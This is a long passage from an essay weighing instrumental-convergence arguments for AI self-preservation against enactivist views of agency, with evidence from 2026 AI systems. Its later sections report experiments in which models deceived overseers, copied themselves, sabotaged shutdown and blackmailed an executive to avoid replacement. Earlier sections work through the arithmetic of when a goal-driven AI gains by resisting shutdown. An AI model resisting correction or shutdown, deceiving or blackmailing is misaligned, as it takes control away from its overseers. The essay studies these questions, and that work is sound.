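Hinton's argument goes back to Steve Omohundro, who called self-protection a "drive" in *The basic AI drives* (2008), meaning a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone who tries to unplug it. If it expects that person to keep trying, it has a reason to kill them, and nothing in its chess goal counts against doing so.

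The philosopher Nick Bostrom explains in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent has this reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future and its presence would help achieve it.

Suppose an AI monitors a hospital ward for infections and gains 1 unit of utility for each day of monitoring, up to 30 days. The staff plan to switch it off after the first day. It can prevent this, but loses 5 units by doing so. It would end up with 1 unit if it allowed the shutdown and 30 − 5 = 25 if it prevented it, so it prevents the shutdown even though survival isn't part of its goal.

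If the task ends on day one, the AI gets 1 unit whether or not it is shut down afterward. Preventing the shutdown would leave it with 1 − 5 = −4, so it has no reason to resist. For a task of *n* days, resisting gives a better result only if the task lasts longer than six days (*n* − 5 > 1). The AI must also think that a shutdown is fairly likely. If the probability of shutdown is *p*, doing nothing on the 30-day task yields 30 − 29*p* on average. This is less than the 25 units it would get by resisting only when *p* is above 5/29, or about 17%.

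Stuart Russell makes a stronger claim in a 2019 exchange archived on LessWrong as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In his simple model, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. However small the risk, the best policy includes pressing the button. This is correct, but only because pressing it has no downside for the robot. The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that attacking people is dangerous for a robot, since they may retaliate. Russell replied that this changed the model, which is true, but the change makes the model more realistic.

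Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, pointed out that a coffee-fetching robot loses its interest in survival once it has delivered the coffee, and its owner can then turn it off. This is a good answer for tasks that end, but many valuable jobs, such as keeping infections down, are ongoing.

### Existence first

Di Paolo imagines a robot that knows how to do things only by doing them. Its skills weaken if it stops practising them, and it overheats if it works too hard. It needs its skills to restore its energy and temperature, so it can neither rest indefinitely nor work without a break. Because everything it does affects whether it can keep going, Di Paolo concludes that it would not be indifferent to anything it did.

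Current language models don't have this kind of autonomy. According to Quanta Magazine, a chatbot would have it only if its output helped to maintain the model that produced it, so that saying the wrong thing could make the model fall apart. The essay concludes that self-preservation has to be an agent's core goal rather than a subgoal.

As a claim about behaviour, this is wrong. The ward AI resists shutdown only because of the goal it was assigned, and it need not be precarious, in the enactivists' sense of falling apart unless it acts. Di Paolo could still say, perhaps rightly, that the AI only acts as though the shutdown mattered to it, but the staff trying to switch it off would face the same resistance.

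### A new task, a copy and a burnt-out processor

The two accounts of survival have different implications when something threatens the system but not its goal, or the goal but not the system. Neither Hinton nor Di Paolo works through such cases in the essay, but what their positions imply is fairly clear.

Suppose the staff leave the AI running after day one but move it to the billing department. By its original goal, the move is as bad as a shutdown, because the AI earns 1 unit either way. So it has the same reason to spend 5 units preventing the move. Omohundro says the chess robot would resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers as well as chess, since it would then play less chess. Bostrom considers keeping one's final goals "even more fundamental than survival" as an instrumental aim.

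An AI in this position might still bargain. If it can't prevent the shutdown, and the staff offer to let it spend half its remaining time on the ward and half on billing, it should accept, because 15.5 units (1 + 14.5) is better than 1. Omohundro similarly expects defeated military systems to accept changes that preserve some of their original goals. If the AI's goal was always to do whatever the staff currently want, moving it to billing changes its task but not its goal, so it has no reason to object.

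Di Paolo's robot would not value work on infections for its own sake. Its choice between that work and billing would depend on whether billing was safer and whether the office was cool. But it might refuse a job that let too many of its skills fade, since those skills are part of what it is trying to maintain.

The two positions differ more sharply when the AI can be copied. Suppose the staff switch the AI off after day one and start a replacement that monitors the ward equally well. If the AI wants the ward monitored, it gets 30 units by accepting the replacement and 25 by resisting. It should even accept a slightly worse replacement. If the replacement earns *r* units a day, accepting is worth 1 + 29*r*, which is more than 25 when *r* is above 24/29, or about 0.83. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* suggests that if two AIs have the same goal, the weaker one may even destroy itself to leave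 the stronger in control.

Whether a replacement would serve an AI's goal depends on exactly what the goal is. An AI that wanted to be the one monitoring the ward would gain nothing from a replacement. Omohundro also expects copies to keep protecting themselves, because each can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Still, Bostrom thinks that software able to duplicate itself need not place much value on any particular body or running program, as long as the goal continues.

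For Di Paolo's robot, a copy would be no substitute for its own survival, because the copy would have its own temperature and energy to maintain. If the building had only one charger, the two robots would compete for it. Hinton's example of an AI that wanted to survive was a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid replacement, after researchers had told it to pursue its goal at all costs. Copying itself is a sensible way for an AI to protect a goal, but it wouldn't save a being that cared about its own existence.

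Finally, suppose the work damages the system. The AI can run its processors gently and earn 1 unit a day for 30 days, or run them so hard that it earns 3 units a day and burns out after 15. Running them hard yields 45 units instead of 30, so the AI should burn itself out. If running them hard would burn it out after only eight days, it would earn 24 units and should run them gently.

Di Paolo's robot would ask to put the work off until tomorrow. An AI pacing itself to finish a long task might do the same, so we couldn't tell from the request whether self-preservation was the root of the system's goals or a by-product of them. We could learn more on the last day of the task, because an AI that wants only to complete its task would have no later work to preserve itself for, but Di Paolo's robot would still want to avoid overheating.

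Living things don't always behave as Di Paolo's account would suggest. A female octopus typically stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch. People run into burning houses for their children. An enactivist can say that such concerns grew out of the need to survive and then came to outweigh it, and Di Paolo says only that a caring system would care *more fundamentally* about existing. But this weakens the prediction, because if a concern can come to outweigh survival in an octopus, it could do so in a robot, which might then work itself to destruction for its patients.

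### "Not today"

Di Paolo used to ask students at the University of Sussex whether they really wanted an autonomous robot. He said they probably couldn't send it to Mars, because it would tell them the trip was too risky and that they should go themselves. According to Quanta Magazine, a chatbot with real autonomy would be a worse product than one that works for anybody at any hour. It would sometimes fall silent to save its resources, it would have moods and a fixed style, and it might want to talk only about the weather or eighteenth-century coins.

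Such a machine does seem likely to be less obliging, but it wouldn't necessarily be less competent. Surgeons refuse some operations and need sleep, and they are still extremely useful. Enactivists should expect an autonomous machine to be better than an obedient one at problems nobody has defined, because they think only a being with its own concerns can tell what is relevant to such problems. Their account implies that companies can't build a machine that is both obedient and generally competent.

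An autonomous machine would not be safer either. The ward AI stops resisting shutdown when its task ends or a good replacement arrives, but Di Paolo's robot would have a reason to resist in both cases. LeCun argued in the 2019 exchange that instrumental subgoals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones do. If he is right, Di Paolo's robot would be harder to switch off than the ward AI. The Quanta Magazine essay acknowledges that a truly autonomous AI might want to take over the world, so its reassurance depends on the fact that today's systems lack such autonomy.

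### Fetching a cup of coffee

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects Hinton's argument for a different reason. She told Quanta Magazine that a person asked for a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources or making sure nobody can stop them. She thinks the argument rests on confusing intelligence with a caricature of rationality. Following the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, she suggests that people have modelled their AI fantasies on corporations, which do pursue one goal almost regardless of the consequences.

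Mitchell had used a similar argument against Russell on a podcast. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* reports her view that a machine that used up all the energy in the universe on a simple task would lack common sense, and so would not be truly intelligent. But the machine would be just as capable whether or not we called it intelligent.

Mitchell's objection is stronger when it is about people, who don't behave like Omohundro's chess robot. This is partly because conquering the world wouldn't help with an errand as small as getting coffee. But people also leave others alone when taking from them would help, because they care about more than their errand. *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes*, a LessWrong post replying to Mitchell, distinguishes two meanings of "common sense". One is knowledge of facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants. The other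 includes norms, such as that it is bad to murder your friend and take his things. A high-functioning sociopath knows these norms well but has no motivation to follow them, so a machine could also understand them without caring about them.

This is the best reply to Mitchell. It makes the outcome of her example depend on which other values the AI would have. Suppose that the ward AI also cares about respecting the staff's decisions, and that overriding them takes a further *x* units off the value of resisting shutdown. Resisting is now worth 25 − *x*, so this one extra value is enough to make the AI accept the shutdown if *x* is more than 24. But if the same task lasted 300 days, resisting would be worth 295 − *x*, and *x* would have to be more than 294. The longer the task, the more strongly the AI has to care about the staff's decisions to accept the shutdown.

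Mitchell's side can also draw on *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), which separates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. To show that AIs will disempower humanity, one would have to show that they care too little about the consequences to hold back. One way this could happen is what Thorstad calls "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some goal so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs everything else, as the 300-day task outweighs the AI's respect for the staff.

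Thorstad finds no good argument that AIs will be like this, and points out that language models already show considerable moral understanding. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours for research. The refusal is evidence that the model recognises the relevant reasons. It is weaker evidence about what an AI would do in the middle of a long task, and the sociopath would also give the right answer if asked.

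Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. In a 2021 paper, Alexander Turner and colleagues counted the ways of assigning rewards to the states an agent can reach. In a very simple case, an agent chooses one of three states, one of which is "off", and stays there for ever. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in some order, "off" is best in two of the six possible orders. With ten states, it is best in only one order in ten, because shutdown is one option among many.

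In reply, Thorstad replaces "off" with Dreamland, a set of eight harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it counts sheep in eight different ways. Two other states remain outside. By the same counting method, the best state is now in Dreamland for 80% of the possible rearrangements of the agent's values. Either engineers could make AIs safe by offering them enough ways to count sheep, or counting states reveals little about what a real agent would choose. The second seems much more likely. An agent acts on the values it has, so it matters little how many rearrangements of them would have led it to act differently.

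Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also tests the idea with randomly chosen desires, and finds that rational agents would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance and toward preserving their desires. The second bias supports Bostrom, though a bias can be small. Thorstad also points out that Gallow doesn't think disempowering people would necessarily keep an agent's options open, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

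The instrumental argument therefore still holds after Mitchell's objection, but in a weaker form than Hinton gave it. A capable agent with a long task has a reason to stay in operation. Whether it acts on that reason depends on how hard it is to resist shutdown, whether something else could finish the job, and what else the agent values. Omohundro's definition of a drive already allowed for this, since a drive in his sense can be counteracted. LeCun thought that designers would obviously add safeguards, as carmakers add brakes, and mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell answered that this proved the opposite, because Facebook had given a system with billions of users the wrong objective.

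### Dangerous without being clever

Enactivists usually conclude that AI without life poses no threat of its own. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, starts from similar biology but worries that engineers might give AI the life it lacks. According to Hossaini's editorial for the special issue *What AI Can Learn from Biology* (2025), the paper first appeared in 2019, so it predates ChatGPT.

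Hossaini argues that intelligence doesn't motivate anything by itself, and that evolution produced agents long before it produced intelligent ones. Bacteria find energy, maintain themselves and reproduce without any thought. In 1998, researchers described a crude robot with a simple neural network that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. If such a robot could also build its own replacements, Hossaini thinks it could spread like zebra mussels and do widespread harm without being clever. This is the reverse of the claim that general competence requires agency, since Hossaini's machines would have agency in the biological sense but very little competence.

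Hossaini therefore proposes physical remedies. These include engineering standards that stop autonomous machines from harvesting energy directly from their environment, plans modelled on epidemiology for containing outbreaks, and audits of digital systems for unexplained energy consumption. Hossaini also proposes a Search for Emergent Agency on the Internet, modelled on the search for radio signals from aliens, to look for anomalies in flows of energy and information.

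These measures have the advantage that inspectors could check compliance by measurement. But a ban on harvesting energy would cover a harmless solar-powered garden lamp and miss a program that spread between data centres using electricity other people had paid for. An audit might catch that program, but probably not the ward AI, which could resist shutdown without using more power than usual.

In the same journal issue, the biologists Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein (2025) reply in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* that machines are unlikely to acquire even minimal agency. They hold that only cells have it. Every organism comes from an earlier organism, and its functions depend on the particular materials it is made of, whereas a hammer can be made of anything hard enough. They also ask whether the AI or its creator would judge if the AI's action had succeeded. They think a machine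 that seems to be an agent reflects the agency of the people who built it, and that the pressing problem is those people's intentions and standards.

Noble and Noble (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, agree that current AI has no agency of this kind. They think organisms get theirs by harnessing chance at every level, from the channels in their cell membranes to their decisions. They compare the way organisms choose to poker rather than chess. But they don't rule out that research could reproduce this by accident, and they want governments to regulate it. Soto and Sonnenschein also support regulation, whether or not machines can ever be true agents.

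Soto and Sonnenschein's doubts about machine agency don't really answer Hossaini's worry about harm. They say that viruses only appear to have agency, because a virus can do nothing without a host cell. Yet the smallpox virus killed hundreds of millions of people without caring about its own existence or working out that it had to survive to achieve something else. The strains that spread were the ones that remained, and the same could be true of a program that copied itself with occasional errors.

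## What do today's AI systems show about competence and agency?

By late 2026, AI systems were capable enough that some of each side's predictions could be tested. On Jaeger's account, algorithms should keep improving at tasks somebody has defined for them, but keep failing when they first have to work out what the problem is. Soares expects systems that get better at long, difficult work to behave more as though they want things. According to the coherence arguments, their preferences should also become more consistent, and Hinton expects them to protect their own existence as a means to their goals. Jaeger and Soares could both be wrong, so evidence against one view doesn't necessarily support the other.

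### Two days of work

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of one of the leading models, reports that the model helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics before its release. The model also scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. These results don't refute Jaeger, who had already counted long proofs among the well-defined tasks that algorithms can do. Proofs are well defined in that logic determines which steps are allowed and a computer can check the result. Finding the right concepts for a proof may be much less well defined than checking it, but it seems fair to judge Jaeger by the distinction he made before these results came in.

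Competence at software work is usually measured by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI completes about half the time. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, reports that it rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours by May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, which runs the tests, placed the company's Claude Mythos Preview near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

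A system that finishes two days' worth of programming has to get past failed tests and wrong guesses and still produce the program somebody asked for. Competence and apparent wanting have therefore risen together, as Soares predicted. But his prediction was almost certain to hold once systems became this competent, because the behaviourist definition counts this kind of persistence as wanting. A more informative test would measure a system's abilities separately from how fully it uses them.

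### Missing the point of the data

Jaeger's prediction is easier to test, because some people have tried giving AI systems ill-defined work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing a graphic, planning research and drafting a short article. Staff graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on those that called for judgment.

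One of the failures is the kind Haugeland wrote about, and Cantwell Smith would call it reckoning without judgment. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, and it set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, though its own limit had caused them. On the hospital ward, the equivalent mistake would be to report an outbreak because the laboratory had switched to a more sensitive test.

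The problem persisted in newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%. In research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

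Picking out the key findings is close to what Jaeger means by relevance, so he can fairly count these results as support for his view. However, people with no theory about caring would have expected them too. After older models failed all three tasks that one Epoch researcher set them, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) offered a simpler explanation, that developers can quickly improve a skill they can measure, and it is much harder to measure whether an article is good than whether a program runs.

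The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the difficulty is measurement, the gap should narrow as developers find better ways to train on human judgments. If machines need concerns of their own, better training should narrow the gap only up to a point.

AI systems' competence has so far shown little sign of reaching a ceiling. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, worth $144,000 in total according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best AI met this standard on six projects (2.5%). By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 met it on about 38 (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.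 Epoch has dropped a basic charting task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try.

Jaeger could answer that a freelance project comes with a client's brief, and that AI systems always master the easy parts of a task first. Both points are reasonable. A model that meets 82% of a list of requirements may miss exactly the 18% that take judgment, and Hong and colleagues warn that the scores may reflect success on the easier items. Still, an employee who completed four-fifths of an open-ended job would have had to notice much of what mattered. The objections fit the claim that algorithms are still worse than people at the problem of relevance, but that is a weaker claim than that they "never even encounter" it.

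### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games designed to be unlike anything a player has seen. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to work them out by trying things. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

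This counts against the idea that a machine can start only once somebody has told it the target state. But the games are still small worlds, because each has a designer, a fixed set of moves and a goal that can be found. The ward has a goal too, but no designer made sure that the records would contain the clues.

Enactivists would do better to focus on learning from failure, which they say a being with something at stake must do. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether models improve through repeated attempts. It suggested that they struggle to do so. Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models went from struggling with another game, Slay the Spire, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty within six months. That improvement, however, came from one model to the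 next, after further work by developers. Freeman's rabbit changes its own brain when a smell does not lead to what it expected, whereas a language model in use normally keeps the parameters it got from training and can only take notes. This is a real difference in self-correction, but it comes from how engineers deploy the models. It would remain if the model could die, and continual training could remove it without giving the model anything to lose.

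### Who leads the research?

AI research is ill-defined work, and AI companies have begun to measure how much of it their models do. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains the purpose of such figures, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports how the company arrived at the 26% estimate. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude rated each task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

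Epoch found that models prefer their own output to better human work, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on Claude's rating of Claude. The measurement also starts after somebody has divided research into tasks, and Jaeger thinks machines can't decide what the tasks are. At OpenAI, AI now does well-defined research jobs that would take a skilled person a few days, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Jaeger would expect this division of labour, but a cautious company would also choose it if its AI could do the rest, so it doesn't show whether the AI could.

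The speed of research as a whole might settle more of the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks inside the company, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice the earlier pace, and that AI assistance probably accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and rests mostly on tasks with clear answers.

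Even a well-established doubling of research speed would be compatible with Jaeger's view. Suppose that human judgment takes up a fifth of the time in a research project and that AI can speed up everything else without limit. The project could then go at most five times as fast. Jaeger's view implies that such a limit exists, though METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within the next year. If research at a company sped up twentyfold with the same people, their judgment could take up at most a twentieth of the time a project used to take, and it would be hard to maintain that they were doing the essential part.

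### Able, but not trying

To separate effort from ability, Everitt and colleagues (2025) first measured language models' abilities on small subtasks. They then worked out how well each model would do on a larger task if it used those abilities fully, and compared this with how it actually did. On the ward, for example, an AI might read records and interpret swabs well enough to find the cause in 80 out of 100 practice cases. If it finds the cause in only 60, it isn't making full use of those abilities.

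On larger tasks that required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan, most of the models tested from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic performed below their capabilities. Models that were more goal-directed on one task tended to be more goal-directed on the others, and encouraging words in the prompt made only a moderate difference.

So goal-directedness behaved like a fairly stable trait of each model, distinct from performance. This counts against treating competence and wanting as the same thing, as Soares nearly does, because a model could improve at a task by becoming more capable without any change in how fully it used its abilities. Soares could reply that the experiment tested early-2025 models on fairly short tasks, and that less goal-directed models would drop out over months of work. The experiment doesn't show whether models have concerns of their own,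 because the researchers assigned every goal.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They start from an earlier definition, under which a mouse has the goal of eating cheese to the extent that assuming it has that goal predicts its movements. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so the definition cannot distinguish a mouse searching for cheese from one wandering at random. The same happens if the cheese is a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. They concede that the method of Everitt and colleagues may avoid such cases, since it is based on what the mouse could have achieved.

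Their more serious worry is that a goal can always be specified in more detail. The mouse might want this cheese or any cheese, now or later, and it might settle for cream cheese. Each extra condition defines a new goal, and many of these goals fit everything the mouse has done so far. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness only shows how well a chosen model fits the system.

Changing the situation can still separate goals that previously predicted the same behaviour. Levine suggests rewiring a thermostat so that it controls an air conditioner instead of a heater. It will then chill the room further whenever the temperature drops, so it was never tracking how to keep the room warm. For language models, the most important change to consider is an interruption. An AI with the goal "find the cause of the infections" would behave the same as one with the goal "find the cause unless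 someone tells you to stop" until the hospital tells it to stop.

Levine adds that experiments on behaviour cannot by themselves establish which goals and beliefs an AI has, because the same actions fit many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world. An AI that keeps working after being told to stop may care more about the task than about the order, or it may believe the order was meant for someone else.

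### Consistent answers and messy failures

In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) counts a system as an agent to the extent that it adapts robustly, in a range of general settings, to achieve coherent goals. A chess program has a coherent goal, but only in one tiny setting. When Ward wrote, language models could handle far more settings, but an irrelevant feature of the prompt could change what they did. The coherence arguments are also about whether such models become more coherent as they become more capable.

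Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. The functions fitted larger models' answers better. Larger models also had fewer cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and their choices between uncertain outcomes came closer to maximising expected utility. No developer would have chosen some of these preferences, such as valuing the lives of people in some countries above those in others.

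This looks like the trend that Grace's argument predicts. But forcing a choice between two options hides the preference gaps that Thornley described, since a system with no preference still has to pick one. When Khan and colleagues (2025) revisited the comparisons between lives and let a model give a neutral answer, much of the apparent ranking disappeared. The models were also only answering questions, and giving consistent answers does not guarantee acting on them, just as a person can consistently say that exercise is valuable without exercising.

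*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele and colleagues, examines what goes wrong when models act or reason at length. If a model attempts the same task many times, its average squared error splits into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

An AI system's bias is how far its average answer is from the truth, and its variance is how much its answers scatter. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. Suppose that 20 patients on a ward have infections. One AI counts 26 every time, so its bias is 6 and its variance and incoherence are both 0. Another counts 14 half the time and 26 the other half, so its bias is 0, its variance is 36 and its incoherence is 1. Both have a total error of 36, but only the first errs in a consistent direction, as a system pursuing the wrong goal might.

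Hägele and colleagues found that, in all their tests, the longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent its failures were. Larger models were sometimes more coherent than smaller ones and sometimes less. They expect future AI accidents to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The result weakens the assumption that capability by itself removes inconsistency. It is less clear what the result shows about goals. A chess player can want to win and still lose in a different way every week, so high variance in failures is compatible with having a goal. The study also measures failures, while Soares's argument is about what it takes to succeed. A system could reach its target nine times out of ten by steering toward it and fail the tenth time at random.

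### A goal from another machine

The results so far concern goals that people assigned or preferences that training produced. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents set about hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Levine reports that another AI agent, rather than a human, had given them that goal.

Jaeger can still trace these agents' abilities, and the agent that instructed them, back to people. Their goal was also still assigned to them. But if a goal can pass from machine to machine without anyone choosing it, its distant human origin does little to reduce the danger to the site under attack.

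The incident also complicates Christiano's objection that a language model's goals are easy to change because users can type new ones. Anyone else who gets a message to the model can do the same, so the lack of lasting goals that may make a system easy to correct may also let outsiders use it for their own purposes.

Such events are a small share of what agents do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, which is still over 20,000 blocked actions. However, a block means only that an action looked dangerous, and an agent can do something dangerous by mistake.

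### Told that it would be switched off

Hinton's example of an AI protecting itself, a chatbot copying itself to avoid replacement, came from tests like those Apollo Research ran in 2024. The researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs, and the models then found out that their operators planned to replace them. When the researchers left out the insistence on the goal, some models still deceived their overseers in some tests, but only rarely. Most of the effect therefore came from the instruction, as one would expect on the instrumental account, because an agent told that nothing else matters has no reason to limit what it does to achieve its goal.

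Palisade Research (2025) gave models a more mundane goal, solving a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model learned that asking for the next problem would cause the computer to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the prompt also told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7. Nobody had mentioned survival, and having a few problems left to solve was apparently enough to lead it to interfere.

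Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, thought the models might be confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated plainly that obeying the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared in the models they tried. The original behaviour is an example of Levine's ambiguity, since it fits both an AI that won't let anything stop its task and an AI that thinks its user would want the task finished. Palisade's later experiments leave some doubt about the second explanation, because certain models still interfered in some versions despite explicit instructions. Telling a model that it would never run again also made it more likely to resist. The instrumental account doesn't explain that difference, because the maths problems go unfinished whether the shutdown is temporary or final.

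In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing the case of an equally good replacement. They put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails contained evidence that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. When there was both a goal conflict and a threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. With neither, there was almost no blackmail. In another version, the model was told that its replacement would pursue the same goal. An AI that cared only about the goal would have had no reason to resist, yet many of the models still resorted to blackmail some of the time.

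Neither Hinton nor Di Paolo has a ready explanation for this. The models had been told that their goal was safe, so unless they doubted that, they weren't protecting it. They also had no metabolism, and no skills that would fade unless maintained, so by Di Paolo's account they can't have cared about their existence. Drexler's suggestion that models reproduce what they have read fits better, since threatened characters in fiction tend to use any secret they know. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it stated that the situation was real (55% of runs) than when it stated that it was being tested (6.5%), which is evidence against the idea that it was only playing along with an obvious story.

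Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The comparisons between conditions are more likely to still hold. They show that a system with no stake in its own existence can act to preserve itself, and that a sentence in its instructions can often stop it from doing so.

### Predictions that could fail

If an enactivist says after every machine success that the task must have been well defined, no result can prove the enactivist wrong. The claim can be tested only if the tasks are named first. Jaeger could pick some of Epoch's tasks, or ask epidemiologists for outbreaks that nobody has explained, and predict that systems without concerns of their own will not reach a professional's standard. He would also have to accept that a general instruction such as "find out what's going on" doesn't make a problem well defined, because human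 employees get instructions like that too. If the machines then succeeded, he could keep his account of what organisms are and give up the claim about performance. He could instead decide that the machines had acquired concerns of their own, but he would then have to drop his premise that algorithms are not agents.

AI-risk theorists can also explain away contrary evidence. If a system shows no stubborn goals, they can say that it isn't capable enough yet or that it is hiding them. The claim that long tasks require behaviourist wanting is hard to refute only because it is nearly a definition. They could test the claim that matters for safety by predicting how hard it will be to redirect systems as their time horizons grow. One test would be to repeat the hospital experiment, switching the task from infections to the laundry bill halfway through, and also to offer an equally good replacement.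 If systems that can work for a month accept both as readily as systems that can work for an hour, then greater competence isn't making their goals harder to change.

Concealment is harder to rule out from behaviour alone, because a system hiding its goals would also accept the laundry task. Researchers would have to examine the system's internal workings, as they did with the Sokoban network, or read the reasoning it writes before acting, as investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. Levine warns that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, so researchers may lose written reasoning as a test when systems become capable enough for the test to matter.

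## Do the two arguments support each other?

Agreement between opponents is good evidence for a claim when they mean the same thing by it and reached it independently. Enactivists and AI-risk theorists both hold that a generally competent system would have to be an agent, but they use different tests for agency. Four examples show how much the tests differ.

| System | Does it want anything, in the behaviourist sense? | Does it have concerns of its own? |
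|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely. It holds a temperature until its sensor sticks. | No. Somebody else chose the temperature, and a cold room does it no harm. |
| Bacterium | A little. It finds sugar from many starting points but can get past few obstacles. | Yes. It makes its own parts and dies without food. |
| Chess engine | Strongly, but only on the board. | No. The goal of checkmate comes from the rules and the programmers. |
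| Language-model agent | Strongly, over a wide range of tasks. | No. People assign its tasks, and its work doesn't keep it in existence. |

Of the systems compared here, only the bacterium has concerns of its own, but AI-risk theorists worry most about the language-model agent. So enactivists and AI-risk theorists can accept the same sentence about agency and still disagree about whether it applies to a given system.

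In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) compare language models with living agents using the three enactivist conditions of individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. A language-model agent arguably meets the asymmetry condition in part, since it may take hundreds of actions after a single instruction. But engineers set the system's boundaries, and its standard of success comes with the task.

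AI researchers usually set looser conditions for agency than enactivists do. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) acknowledges that these conditions are also much looser than those people apply to humans. It defines "functional agency" as requiring, among other things, that a system can choose actions toward a given objective and represent what those actions lead to. An enactivist would object that an agent's objectives must come from the agent itself.

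*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that a system is an agent only relative to someone's decisions about where its boundary lies, what counts as causing its own actions, what counts as pursuing a goal and which changes count as adaptation. For example, a language model may have no lasting goal on its own but have one when combined with the program that keeps repeating its instructions. Enactivists can reply that nobody has to choose a boundary for a cell, because the cell builds its own membrane. If they are right, their test for agency has an answer that doesn't depend on the observer, while the AI-risk test may not have one.

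Jaeger would prefer to replace the term "AI agent" with "algorithm". If AI-risk theorists stopped using "agent", they would have to write that a generally competent system would steer persistently toward certain outcomes. Enactivists might well accept that claim, but they would no longer recognise it as their own conclusion.

### Are the conclusions built into the definitions?

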